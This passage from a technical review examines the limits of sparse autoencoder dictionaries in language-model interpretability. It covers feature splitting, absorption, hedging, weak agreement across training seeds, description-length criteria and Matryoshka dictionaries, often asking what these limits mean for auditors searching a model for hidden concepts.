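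Marks put only about 35% of interpretability's expected value in finding the unexpected. He saw more value in using dictionaries when people know what they want to remove from a model's reasoning but have no data that isolates it. The gender-bias test was meant to represent such a case. A classifier has to guess people's professions from short biographies, but gender and profession are correlated in its training data, so it learns to rely on gender. A researcher can find the latents the classifier uses that seem to be about gender and switch them off, without needing any examples that break that correlation.

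He admitted that the success of deleting gendered words made this test less impressive, but he still thought the underlying idea was sound. Another participant doubted that the situation would come up often in practice, since people who can afford interpretability research can usually also afford to collect better data.

Grain matters more for this use than Marks's relaxed attitude might suggest. If the dictionary has a latent for "female nurse" instead of separate latents for "female" and "nurse", switching it off removes some information about profession along with the information about gender, while leaving it on keeps the bias. The researcher needs a dictionary that separates these two concepts, though it doesn't have to be canonical.

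### Discovering unknown concepts

In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to reconcile the negative results with the successes. Probing and steering start with a named concept that the method has to detect or produce. In the tasks where dictionaries had done well, the concept was the output. Peng and colleagues dropped "Not to Act on Known Concepts" from the title of the version they presented at a conference in 2026, and they softened the abstract, which had originally claimed that the distinction "cleanly separates" the positive from the negative results.

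They have a simple explanation for the negative results. A dictionary's reconstruction cannot contain more information about a text than the original activations, so a probe on the activations should have the advantage when there are enough labelled examples. Prompting is good at steering because developers train chatbots to follow instructions. But neither a probe nor a prompt will give a researcher a list of candidate concepts to pick the relevant ones from.

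One of their two main examples is a study of what makes people click on news headlines. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the latents that best predicted clicks, and had a language model describe each one. This produced hypotheses of the form "headlines that mention X get more clicks", which they could test separately. More of these hypotheses were statistically significant than those produced by topic models, word counts or directly prompting a language model, and human raters found them more helpful. The same five people worked on that study and the position paper, so the example isn't independent.

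The other example comes from Anthropic, where researchers used a close relative of sparse autoencoders to study how a model writes rhyming couplets. The first line ended with "grab it" and the model ended the second with "rabbit". Before the model began the second line, a latent for words that rhyme with "it" and a latent for "rabbit" were both active. This suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme, and the researchers confirmed it by intervening on the model.

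Peng and colleagues point out that this discovery depended on the precision of the latents. If the "rabbit" latent had responded to all animals, nobody could have told whether the model was planning the rhyme or improvising. The researchers also used the broader latent for rhyming words. They therefore needed latents at two quite different grains to explain a single line of verse, which fits the pragmatic view that no one grain suits every purpose.

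They also explain why unreliable latents can still be useful for discovery. If a latent for headlines about protests misses half of them, a detector built on it will too. But a researcher can use the latent only to form the hypothesis that protests attract clicks, then test that hypothesis on headlines that a person or another model has labelled. The test doesn't involve the latent, so the latent's faults don't affect the conclusion.

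The strength of this defence depends on how well other methods make discoveries. The dataset faults that latents exposed were discoveries, but linear probes could expose them too. In the DeepMind discussion, one commenter thought it unclear whether dictionaries generate better hypotheses than methods that require less setup and don't use the model's internals. Nanda agreed that most of the attractive applications were in discovery, but was unsure whether discovery should be the field's main focus.

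### An overcorrection?

Garriga-Alonso thinks the mood has swung too far, from great excitement in 2024 to people telling him that sparse autoencoders don't work. They never helped him in his own research, which was on small networks that he could analyse by hand, but he says they work to some extent now and could work very well in future. He overstates the change at DeepMind when he describes the team as stopping work on dictionaries and moving to probes. The team kept dictionaries as a tool and planned to study several other things.

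Garriga-Alonso accepts many of the criticisms. Dictionaries still explain only about 80% of the variance in activations, and many latents make no sense. One study found that the usual method of having a language model describe the latents seemed to work as well on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, as on trained ones. He thinks this is more likely to show that the automatic descriptions are poor, and he expects them to improve as the models that write them improve.

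His most useful reply to worries about missing latents is a technique he credits to Marks. The original activation vector equals the dictionary's reconstruction plus an error, $x = \hat{x} + e$. A researcher tracing how the model produces an answer can treat $e$ as one more component, next to the latents, and measure how much it affects the answer. If it has little effect, the latents account for that piece of behaviour even though they miss plenty of other things. If it has a large effect, the latents are missing something important. An auditor can therefore check whether a dictionary is adequate for one behaviour without knowing whether it is complete. But this works only for behaviour the auditor has already seen, and it can't rule out that the error will matter on an input nobody has tried.

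The grain problem threatens Garriga-Alonso's argument more than Peng and colleagues' argument. He values dictionaries as the best attempt so far to find the concepts a model uses to think, and believes that finding those concepts is the only way to understand models fully. If models have no definite set of such concepts, better engineering won't find one. He allows that the current picture of concepts as directions may be wrong, and hopes that dictionaries will improve once somebody has a better picture.

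### What discovery still requires

Using sparse autoencoders for discovery avoids one part of the grain problem. A researcher who checks each hypothesis by other means doesn't need the latent that suggested it to be atomic, or to appear in every dictionary. Even if a wider dictionary would have split the latent in three, the researcher can still accept or reject the hypothesis based on its own test.

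The choice of grain does affect which hypotheses come up in the first place. Take the search for concepts that predict clicks. Suppose $n$ headlines activate a latent, these headlines get $\delta$ more clicks than average, and clicks vary between headlines with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the rest of the collection is much larger, the strength of the statistical evidence is roughly

$$z = \frac{\delta\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}.$$

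Suppose a broad latent has $z = 6$, which is very strong evidence. If a wider dictionary splits it into ten latents of equal size, each covers a tenth of its headlines, and $z$ falls to $6/\sqrt{10}$, or about 1.9. That would be borderline in a single test and would look like chance in a search through thousands of latents.

A dictionary that is too coarse causes the same loss. Suppose that only one of the ten narrow concepts affects clicks, and that a latent for it would have $z = 6$. A broad latent covers ten times as many headlines, but their average advantage is only $\delta/10$, so $z$ again comes to about 1.9. In both cases the researcher misses a real effect because the latents have the wrong breadth, and couldn't tell this from the results. Searching dictionaries of several widths makes this less likely, but requires more tests and produces more false alarms to sort out.

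Later checks can therefore remove bad hypotheses, but they can't recover good ones the dictionary missed. Composition can also hide a hypothesis if every headline that activates a latent combines the relevant concept with something that cancels its effect.

So using a dictionary for discovery mostly lowers the standard it has to meet. It has to produce some true and surprising findings, not all of them. That is usually enough in social science, where any new predictor of clicks is worth having. But an auditor may be looking for one particular danger, and other correct discoveries about the model won't make up for missing it.

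## Whether wider dictionaries refine narrower ones as a taxonomy does

If wider dictionaries refined narrower ones as a taxonomy does, their features would nest, every case would have a place at each width, and repeated training runs would agree. Sparse dictionaries fall short on all three conditions. Some of these shortfalls do little harm, but others would give an auditor a false result with no sign that anything was wrong.

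### Latents with several parents

Stitching had already shown that some latents in wide dictionaries resemble several latents in narrow ones, so the links between two widths don't form a tree. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026), Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues looked for hierarchies inside single dictionaries. They trained six types of sparse autoencoder on the internal vectors of three models that process images: CLIP, trained on captioned images; DINOv2, trained on images alone; and Gemma 4 E2B, which handles both text and images. Nearly all the dictionaries had 6,144 latents, with 64 active at a time.

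To find a hierarchy, the researchers compared when latents were active, using 500,000 images for CLIP and DINOv2 and fewer for Gemma. They counted one latent as the parent of another if it was active in at least 90% of the cases where the other was, giving more weight to cases where the child was strongly active. They then removed very rare latents, small isolated groups, and redundant links, such as a link from "bird" to "hen" when "chicken" lies between them.

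In a tree, every latent below the top has one parent. Most of the dictionaries trained on CLIP had more than that on average:

| Type of dictionary | Latents in the hierarchy | Links | Parents per child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (keeps the 64 most active latents) | 2,120 | 3,011 | 1.5 |
| Groups of latents with different penalties | 974 | 2,641 | 3.2 |
| Matryoshka, nested widths | 1,012 | 1,683 | 1.8 |
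| Matryoshka, nested sparsity levels | 3,341 | 6,170 | 2.1 |
| Built-in tree (H-SAE) | 6,137 | 5,776 | 1.0 |

The last column is the number of links divided by the number of latents that have a parent. The sixth type, which builds its reconstruction one latent at a time, produced no hierarchy on CLIP, probably because its latents for similar things are rarely active together.

A feature can reasonably have several parents. A tennis racket belongs under both tennis and sports equipment, and Grandien and colleagues deliberately chose a definition of hierarchy that allows for this. Having several parents does break the comparison with biological ranks, but it matters little to an auditor. If a child is active only when both of its parents are, an auditor who finds either parent inactive can rule the child out.

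More worryingly, the standard dictionary's hierarchy contained only about a third of its latents. An auditor who read the broad latents first and then followed the links down from the suspicious ones would never reach the other two-thirds.

The hierarchy also depended heavily on the training method. From the same CLIP vectors, the six methods produced hierarchies of between zero and 6,137 latents. The largest was a tree only because its design forces each child to have one parent, and its contents made little sense. One parent stood for kitchens and living rooms, for example, while its children had no clear connection to either. The researchers also measured roughly how specific each latent was by the similarity of the images that activate it. They tried this measure on ImageNet, a collection of pictures that people have sorted into a hierarchy, and the child was more specific than its parent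 in 94% of links. In the largest hierarchy from the six methods, this was true of almost no links.

Other dictionaries came closer to a taxonomy. One trained on CLIP had a latent for birds, with chickens below it and roosters, hens and eggs below those, though it also put angels under birds. Another of its latents covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards, presumably because CLIP learned from captions that use the word "pool" for all three. That grouping would be a mistake in a scientific taxonomy, but it might be a useful finding for an auditor, who wants to know how the model groups things.

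This evidence comes from image models and dictionaries of essentially one width, so it shows how well broad and narrow latents fit together within a dictionary, not whether a wider dictionary refines a narrower one. But the same problem matters in both cases, because a broad latent can be inactive when a narrower one activates in its place.

### A latent for words that start with S

To study this failure, Chanin and colleagues used the first letter of a word, a broad property whose every instance they could check. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts containing lines such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to supply, and recorded the activations at that word. They trained a linear probe for each letter, then looked for the latent closest to each probe in the Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. No dictionary's latents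 identified first letters as well as the probes did.

One of the narrower dictionaries, trained on an early layer, has a latent that appears to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its activations that are on S words with the share of S words it activates on, was 0.81 out of 1. But it was not active on "short", even though the model can spell the word and the probe classified it correctly. A latent for "short" in its various forms was active instead.

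The researchers tested whether this second latent also carried the information about the letter. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the S latent's. However, it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. When they set it to zero, the model's score for S, relative to its average score for the other letters, fell by more than 6. Setting any other latent to zero changed this relative score by less than 0.5. After they removed only the S component from the second latent's direction, setting that latent to zero no longer had a significant effect.

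The "short" latent had therefore absorbed the S feature. Someone reading the texts that activate the S latent would see one S word after another and have no reason to suspect an exception.

### Why the exception lowers the loss

The loss rewards absorption whenever one feature never appears without another. Let the unit vector $d_1$ stand for "starts with S" and a perpendicular unit vector $d_2$ for "short". An ordinary S word then produces the activation vector $x = d_1$, while "short" produces $x = d_1 + d_2$. Chanin and colleagues consider a family of dictionaries in which a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

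$$f_1 = \max\big(0,\ (d_1 - \delta d_2)\cdot x\big), \qquad f_2 = \max(0,\ d_2 \cdot x), \qquad \hat{x} = f_1\, d_1 + f_2\,(d_2 + \delta d_1).$$

An ordinary S word gives $f_1 = 1$ and $f_2 = 0$, so $\hat{x} = d_1$, as it should be. "Short" gives $f_1 = 1 - \delta$ and $f_2 = 1$, and the reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = (1-\delta)\,d_1 + d_2 + \delta d_1 = d_1 + d_2,$$

which is also correct. The value of $\delta$ makes no difference to the reconstruction error. But the sum of the two activations on "short" is $2 - \delta$, so the L1 penalty falls steadily as $\delta$ rises. At $\delta = 1$, the S latent is off, and L0 on this word drops from 2 to 1.

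In this calculation, the second direction can grow longer than 1, which most training methods don't allow. If its length is fixed at 1, full absorption still lowers the penalty as much as a single latent for "blue square" does.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect by training a dictionary on synthetic data with four features, one present in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. When the features were independent, the dictionary found all four. When one of the rarer features appeared only together with the common one, the latent for the common feature did not activate on inputs containing both, so it missed a fifth of the common feature's occurrences. The dictionary had exactly as many latents as there were features, so choosing the correct width doesn't prevent absorption.

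In less regular data, absorption is often partial. When the researchers varied the strength of the common feature, its latent usually activated at about 0.2 instead of 1 on inputs with both features, and did not activate if the common feature was weak. When they let the rarer feature appear alone 5% of the time, the common feature's latent activated at 0.67 on inputs with both. An auditor who counted only activations above some threshold might miss many of these weak ones.

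### How often it happens

Chanin and colleagues also measured how often real dictionaries absorb first letters. For each letter, they identified the latent or small group of latents that seemed to represent it. They then looked for words that the probe classified correctly but on which all of these latents were inactive. They counted such a word as absorbed only if some other latent pointed partly in the probe's direction and affected the model's answer much more than any other latent did. The absorption rate is the share of correctly classified words that were absorbed.

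The absorption rate rose with dictionary width and sparsity. It varied widely from letter to letter, but the researchers found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of Gemma Scope dictionaries and some they trained themselves on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The figures are probably underestimates, because the definition excludes words whose letter several latents absorb together and words on which the main latent is still weakly active.

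Auditors need wide dictionaries to find rare concepts, but greater width makes the latents for broad concepts less reliable.

Making the dictionary less sparse doesn't solve the problem either. The first-letter latents in the sparsest dictionaries were usually right when active but missed many words, while those in the least sparse caught more words but were often active on the wrong ones. The best balance came at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second, though it varied by letter.

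Absorption also seems to interfere with editing. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter that the model gave for a word by switching off the latent for the right letter and turning on the latent for another. This worked better with the narrower dictionaries. Even then, the edit completely changed the model's answer for some words and had no effect on others, as one would expect if different latents carried the letter for different words.

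In the image dictionaries, Grandien and colleagues found a milder form of absorption that the first-letter measure would not detect. Even when parent and child were both active, the parent's activation often fell as the child's rose. They call this soft absorption and found it in every type of dictionary that had a hierarchy to examine. A broad latent's activation therefore can't be read as the strength of the evidence for a broad concept. A photograph that strongly activates "tennis serve" might activate "tennis" only faintly.

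Spelling is an unusual property, so these rates shouldn't be applied directly to deception or hidden goals. But the argument about the loss applies whenever one feature implies another. For example, a feature for concealing a trade would imply a general one for concealment, if the model has both.

### Dictionaries that are too narrow

A narrower dictionary shows less absorption, but it can have the opposite fault. If it has no latent for a child feature, the parent's latent may take on part of the child's direction. In a 2025 paper, David Chanin, Tomáš Dulka and Adrià Garriga-Alonso call this feature hedging.

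Suppose a dictionary has only one latent, and the data contains dogs, a fifth of which are labradors. Let "dog" and "labrador" be perpendicular directions of length 1. If the latent points along "dog", it reconstructs the other dogs perfectly but misses the "labrador" component of every labrador, for an average squared error of 0.20 per dog. If it tilts about 13 degrees towards "labrador", the average error falls to 0.153, the lowest possible with one latent. The reconstruction of every other dog then includes about 0.22 of the "labrador" direction, but the total error on labradors falls by more than the error on other dogs rises.

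Hedging in this example comes entirely from the reconstruction error, whereas absorption comes from the sparsity penalty. A second latent removes the reason for hedging, since the labrador direction can have its own latent, but the dictionary can then lower its sparsity penalty by absorbing "dog" into that latent. Neither width gives one clean latent for dogs and another for labradors.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, reaches a similar conclusion in a more general setting. He shows that at a local minimum of the loss, if a dictionary has a "dog" latent but no "labrador" latent, the "dog" latent has to include the labrador direction, even if that direction is perpendicular to the dog direction. But a missing feature that varies as widely when the latent is off as when it is on can stay in the reconstruction error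 without affecting the latent.

Hedging makes a broad latent represent its concept less faithfully. An auditor who increased the "dog" latent to see what the model does with dogs would also push the model slightly towards labradors, and couldn't detect this by reading the texts that activate the latent.

### When a parent and child can coexist

Dorrell's main result explains why splitting and absorption are so common. It concerns an idealised dictionary with an L1 penalty, in which the activations can take whatever values minimise the loss, without an encoder to compute them. For two latents $a$ and $b$, let $\theta$ be the angle between their directions, and rescale the activity of $b$ as

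$$\tilde{f}_b = \frac{f_b}{\text{average of } f_b} - 1,$$

so that it equals $-1$ when $b$ is off. If no small change can lower the loss, then $-\cos\theta$ must lie between the lowest and highest values that $\tilde{f}_b$ takes on the inputs where $a$ is off.

Unrelated sparse features easily satisfy this condition. When $a$ is off, $b$ is sometimes off and sometimes strongly active, so $\tilde{f}_b$ ranges from $-1$ to well above 1, and any angle is allowed. But suppose $a$ is "dog" and $b$ is "labrador". Inputs without a dog never contain a labrador, so $\tilde{f}_b$ is always $-1$ on them. The condition then requires $\cos\theta = 1$, so the two latents must point in the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain a "dog" latent and a distinct "labrador" latent that is active only when "dog" is.

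The dictionary can split "dog" into a latent for each breed, or keep one latent for labradors and another for all other dogs. Dorrell points out that the second option, absorption, is a kind of splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the others". Both options produce latents that are never active together. Such latents are stable if their directions are perpendicular, or at any angle if each is off at least half the time.

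The comparison with taxonomy is weakened because a taxonomy can classify an animal as both a dog and a labrador, while the training loss pushes a dictionary to represent it as only one of them. The absence of a hierarchy among the dictionary's latents is therefore no evidence that the model has none.

Dorrell tested the condition on a published dictionary for one layer of GPT-2 Small. He found no violations among the roughly 14 million pairs formed by 3,700 sufficiently active latents on the English web text used for training. He did find violations on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, often because one latent was never active without another. For example, a latent for French loan words is rarely active in English, but it was active so widely in French text that it was active whenever a latent for words meaning "as" or "like" was.

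Two latents can therefore exclude each other on one kind of text and be parent and child on another. An auditor who worked out how latents relate on ordinary text couldn't rely on those relations for unusual inputs.

The theory also predicts that latents split further as width grows. If two latents are active on an input, a single new latent that points straight at that input can reconstruct it just as well with a smaller L1 penalty. If the dictionary is wide enough, the best one therefore has a latent for each direction from the decoder's offset to an input, except that inputs close enough to the offset need none. In this limit, new latents stop helping only when the error on every input is smaller than a bound set by $\lambda$. The data and the penalty therefore determine where splitting ends, rather than the concepts that the model uses.

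Trained dictionaries may never reach such an optimum. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, built artificial data from 256 known features in 64 dimensions. In most settings, some features were children that appeared only with a parent. None of 200 trained dictionaries recovered all the features, and none merged two features into one latent in the way the theory predicts. The dictionaries reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but used roughly 12 to 28 times as many active latents as there were active features. A typical feature's closest latent had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to 0.7. Another 3,300 dictionaries, trained with a more common method, also failed to recover all the features or merge any in the predicted way.

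This data was harder than Chanin and colleagues' four-feature example. About eight features were active at once when none depended on another, compared with an average of 0.4 in theirs, and the space had far fewer dimensions than features. Plascencia's result shows that the theory, which concerns optimal dictionaries, can't be assumed to describe trained ones, but it doesn't refute the theory. The best evidence for absorption in language models is still the direct measurement on first letters. Plascencia's dictionaries also show the risk of judging a dictionary by its reconstruction error, since their error was close to zero even though they recovered almost none of the true features.

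### Two dictionaries of the same width

If zoologists agreed on a rank but kept producing different families, they would have a more basic problem than choosing a rank. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether dictionaries have this problem. They trained pairs of dictionaries on the same layer with the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights.

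Latents have no natural order, so the researchers first had to match them across the two dictionaries. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which gives each latent exactly one partner in the other dictionary and maximizes the average similarity between partners. They ran it once on the latents' directions and once on their encoder weights. A latent counted as shared if both runs gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

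For Pythia 160M, 42% of about 32,000 latents were shared, compared with 30% of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. The similarities fell into two distinct groups, one high and one low, which makes the cutoff of 0.7 less arbitrary.

Leask and colleagues had found much closer agreement between GPT-2 Small dictionaries of the same width, but those dictionaries were narrower and trained with an L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty, both the standard design and a variant called Gated, agreed more across seeds than the newer TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of the most active latents.

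Agreement between dictionaries also fell as they became wider, and Paulo and Belrose conclude that dictionaries seem to diverge with scale. If wider dictionaries were approaching a complete list of the model's true features, agreement should rise. Insufficient training may explain part of the decline, since agreement rose with longer training, and a wider dictionary has more rare latents to learn from the same data.

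They doubt that absorption is the main cause. Absorption becomes less common as more latents are active at once, but agreement between seeds fell when they allowed more active latents. They think the seeds disagree because the loss has many local optima, so different starting points lead to different solutions.

Training more dictionaries reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary still had no match in any of the other eight. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the trend best, which suggests that some latents would remain unique however many dictionaries one trained.

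Unshared latents were harder to interpret on average, but many were not simply noise. One dictionary had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The latent matched to it in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and a vague description about characters inside longer words. An auditor who trained only the second dictionary would not have found a latent for these country names.

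The two dictionaries may have more than 30% or 42% of their information in common, because one-to-one matching can't detect a concept that one dictionary represents with a single latent and the other with a combination of several. Zoologists could likewise group the same animals in different ways. But without a known way to convert between the two dictionaries, a second auditor can't check the first auditor's list by comparing it with a new list.

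Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind's team that all the Gemma Scope dictionaries started from the same random seed. They suspect this is why another group found good agreement between Gemma Scope dictionaries for neighbouring layers. Auditors who compare these dictionaries might overestimate how well independently trained ones would agree.

### Which failures grouping can repair

An auditor can easily repair a clean split by treating the resulting latents as one. In one Gemma Scope dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lowercase l. A probe that used both had an F1 score about 0.08 higher than a probe that used one, and each further latent added less than 0.01, so grouping just these two loses almost nothing. Grouping also works for composed latents if each one can belong to several groups.

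Absorption is harder to repair because the auditor first has to notice it. It leaves a trace in the absorbing latent, whose direction includes part of the broad latent's direction. In the synthetic data, the broad latent's encoder also had a negative weight on the feature that kept it from firing. Chanin and colleagues suggest that this mismatch between encoder and decoder might help detect absorption, though it can have other causes.

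The trace can be faint, as absorbing latents typically had a cosine similarity of between 0.05 and 0.15 with the probe. Activation vectors in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 entries, so two random directions have a similarity of around 0.02 in absolute value. Among 16,384 random directions, practically none would reach a similarity of 0.12 with the probe, but about 130 would reach 0.05. An auditor could probably find the "short" latent this way, but would have to pick out weaker cases from many false ones. Labelled examples would make this much easier, but the auditor could also use them to train a linear probe, which would detect the property without the latents.

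Grouping latents cannot recover a concept that has no latent, or separate a child's direction from a parent's latent once hedging has mixed the two. To do either, the auditor needs another dictionary, usually a wider one. Pooling dictionaries trained with different seeds would recover some of the latents that any one of them lacks, but would also add many near-duplicates.

So only one of the two inferences that make taxonomy useful still holds. If the "short" latent is active, the word starts with S, just as every lion is a cat. But the word may still start with S when the S latent is inactive.

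An auditor can reduce the risk by reading every latent that is active on a text instead of watching a single broad one, because absorption moves information to another latent but keeps it in the dictionary. But the auditor then depends on the description of that other latent, and a description based on the texts that activate it would be "the word short", with no mention of S. If a latent for refund requests had absorbed part of a general latent for deception, the auditor might see only that the model was dealing with a refund.

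## Whether a better method could single out one grain

A model may have no definite set of features for a dictionary to find, or it may have one but the training loss may lead dictionaries away from it. Splitting, composition and absorption can all lower the loss, so a dictionary could show all three even if the model had a definite set of features. In that case, a different way of training dictionaries, or of choosing between them, might find that set.

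### Two explanations of splitting

Even researchers who assume that true features exist disagree about why latents split. Bricken and colleagues took the most finely split features to be the true ones. Till thought the true features might be fewer and atomic, such as "mathematics" and "topology", and the finer latents might be mixtures of them.

The latents that result from a split usually point in similar directions. This could be because the finest features are the true ones and the model stores related features close together, or because the true features are atomic and the latents are mixtures that share a component. It is also hard to distinguish these explanations with meta-SAEs, which break latents into shared parts.

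The explanations differ more about what a better method would find. If the finest features are the true ones, splitting should stop at some width, and the broad latents should disappear permanently. If the true features are atomic, a method with no bias towards mixtures should keep "mathematics" as a latent alongside "topology", and their directions should be less similar. If a model has no definite features, the number of features found may keep growing under any method.

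### Description length

One proposal is to choose the dictionary that gives the shortest description of the activations. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, imagine sending a model's activations to a friend who has the decoder. For each input, the message has to state which latents are active and how strongly. Its description length is the number of bits this takes, which is at most about

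$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 m),$$

where $B$ is the number of bits for each latent's strength and $\log_2 m$ is the number needed to pick out one latent from $m$. Widening a dictionary usually lowers L0 but makes each latent more expensive to identify, so the message doesn't keep getting shorter.

For a GPT-2 Small dictionary with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for the raw activations. A dictionary with one latent for every possible 128-token text would have an L0 of 1. Ayonrinde and colleagues give a figure of 13,993 bits for this dictionary, but they appear to have multiplied the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them. The correct figure is about 2,006, which is still higher than 1,405, but by much less. The comparison also favors the 25,000-latent dictionary, because it reconstructs the activations only approximately.

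The difference between sparsity and description length is clearest with two yes-or-no features, A and B. A dictionary can have one latent for each. Or it can have three latents that are never active together, for A alone, B alone, and both. The three-latent dictionary always has the lower L0 if A and B ever occur together, because it then uses one latent instead of two. To work out the length of the message, let $H(p)$ be the average number of bits needed to report whether something with probability $p$ has happened:

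$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The two-latent dictionary costs $H(p_A) + H(p_B)$ bits per input, and the three-latent one costs $H(p_A - p_{AB}) + H(p_B - p_{AB}) + H(p_{AB})$, where $p_{AB}$ is the probability that both features are present. If each feature is present in 10% of inputs, the results are:

| Inputs with both features | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
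|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 2% | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.938 | 0.946 |
| 3% | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.938 | 0.859 |

The third latent lowers L0 in every row, but it shortens the message only when the features coincide in more than about 2.5% of inputs, which is 2.5 times the rate expected by chance. Description length therefore gives a reason to split some concepts and not others.

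Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the criterion on images of handwritten digits, comparing dictionaries with the same reconstruction error. The widest and sparsest dictionary had latents that looked like whole digits from the dataset, and the densest had latents for small fragments. The shortest description came from a dictionary in between, whose latents looked like pen strokes that several digits share. The result is encouraging, but nobody knows in advance what the equivalent of pen strokes should be in a language model.

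To apply the criterion, the researcher must also choose how much error to tolerate, whether to measure that error in the activations or in the model's predictions, and how precisely to specify each latent's strength. A stricter error tolerance may justify finer latents.

The choice of code matters even more. The two-latent and three-latent dictionaries carry the same information about A and B, so a code that described all the latents jointly would need the same number of bits for either. The bits in the table differ only because the code describes each latent separately. Ayonrinde and colleagues have a good reason to use such a code, since people need to be able to understand one latent without considering all the others. But the model may not be built to suit the people who use the dictionary.

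For a parent and child feature, changing the code can reverse which dictionary gives the shorter description. Suppose that 10% of inputs mention an animal and half of those mention a bird. A dictionary with absorption has one latent for birds and another for all other animals, and needs 0.573 bits per input. A dictionary with latents for "animal" and "bird" needs 0.755 bits if each is described separately. But if the message includes the state of the "bird" latent only when the "animal" latent is active, it needs 0.569 bits, slightly less than with absorption. Ayonrinde and colleagues recommend this hierarchical code and show that it is never longer than the absorbed version, but they did not train a dictionary to use it.

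### The coastline test

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the number of features in a network grows as its dictionary gets wider, the way a coastline's measured length grows, perhaps without limit, as the ruler gets shorter. The networks had 64 neurons and were trained to judge whether a group of four bits contained an odd or even number of ones. There were only three such groups, which limits how many meaningful features the networks could have.

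The researchers did not simply count latents. They worked out each latent's share $p_i$ of the total activation and computed the number of "effective features",

$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}.$$

A thousand equally active latents give $F = 1{,}000$, but if a few latents account for most of the activation, $F$ is much smaller.

They trained dictionaries with between 32 and 1,024 latents, using several weights for the sparsity penalty. With a weight of 0.1 or more, $F$ levelled off as the dictionaries grew. At 0.01, it kept rising up to the largest dictionary, which they attribute to the dictionary splitting single features into spurious finer ones. At 10, the penalty suppressed the features entirely.

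The levelling-off is some evidence against the view that features must multiply forever, at least for a tiny network with a known task. However, $F$ barely changes when rare latents split. If a latent accounts for 0.1% of the activation and splits into ten equal parts, $F$ rises by only 0.2%. A dictionary could keep splitting thousands of rare concepts, the ones auditors worry about most, while $F$ stayed almost flat.

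We also can't infer how many features the network has from the level at which $F$ settles. Bereska and colleagues warn that the absolute numbers change with the dictionary's settings, so they recommend comparing only networks measured in the same way. Dorrell's theory implies that splitting stops even if the network has no preferred set of features, and that where it stops depends on the penalty.

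Even if the count is stable, the latents could be wrong. Suppose that every input contains two features at right angles, in varying proportions, and produces an activation vector of length 1. A correct dictionary has two latents, reconstructs every input perfectly and has an L0 of 2. Another dictionary has 1,000 latents, with directions picked at random between the two features. Practically every input lies within half a degree of one of these latents, so a single latent can reconstruct it with a squared error below 0.0001. If the penalty for each active latent is larger than that, the random dictionary has the lower loss because it is so wide, even though nearly all of its latents stand for arbitrary mixtures of the two features.

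With more features in each input, covering all possible mixtures takes vastly more random directions, so this extreme case is unlikely in a language model. But it shows why a lower loss doesn't prove that a wide dictionary is closer to the truth than a narrow one, and why some researchers have tried to change the loss.

### Several grains in one dictionary

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several widths at once. Their main dictionary for Gemma 2 2B has 65,536 latents in a fixed order. The first 2,048 have to reconstruct the activations on their own, and so do the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and the full set. The loss adds up the five reconstruction errors:

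$$L(x) = \sum_{m \in \{2048,\,\dots,\,65536\}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2,$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. A further term, which the formula leaves out, keeps latents from falling permanently inactive. The name comes from Russian nesting dolls.

The nesting penalizes absorption. Suppose the latent for words starting with S is among the first 2,048, while the latent for "short" comes later. If the S latent's activation on "short" falls from 1 to $1 - \delta$, the full dictionary can make up the difference, but the first 2,048 latents can't, and their squared error on that word rises by $\delta^2$. An L1 penalty on the full dictionary falls by $\lambda\delta$. The net change in loss, $\delta^2 - \lambda\delta$, is lowest at $\delta = \lambda/2$. So with $\lambda = 0.1$, the S latent would stay active at 95% of its proper strength, whereas an ordinary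 dictionary would lower its loss by switching it off.

In a four-layer model trained on children's stories, a dictionary with 300 latents had one for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an ordinary dictionary with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent was not active on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka dictionary with 25,000 latents had a latent for "Lily" and still had one for female words, including "Lily".

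On Gemma 2 2B, with about 40 latents active per token, the gains were large and the costs modest:

| | Matryoshka | Ordinary dictionary (BatchTopK) |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |
| Training time | about 50% longer | baseline |

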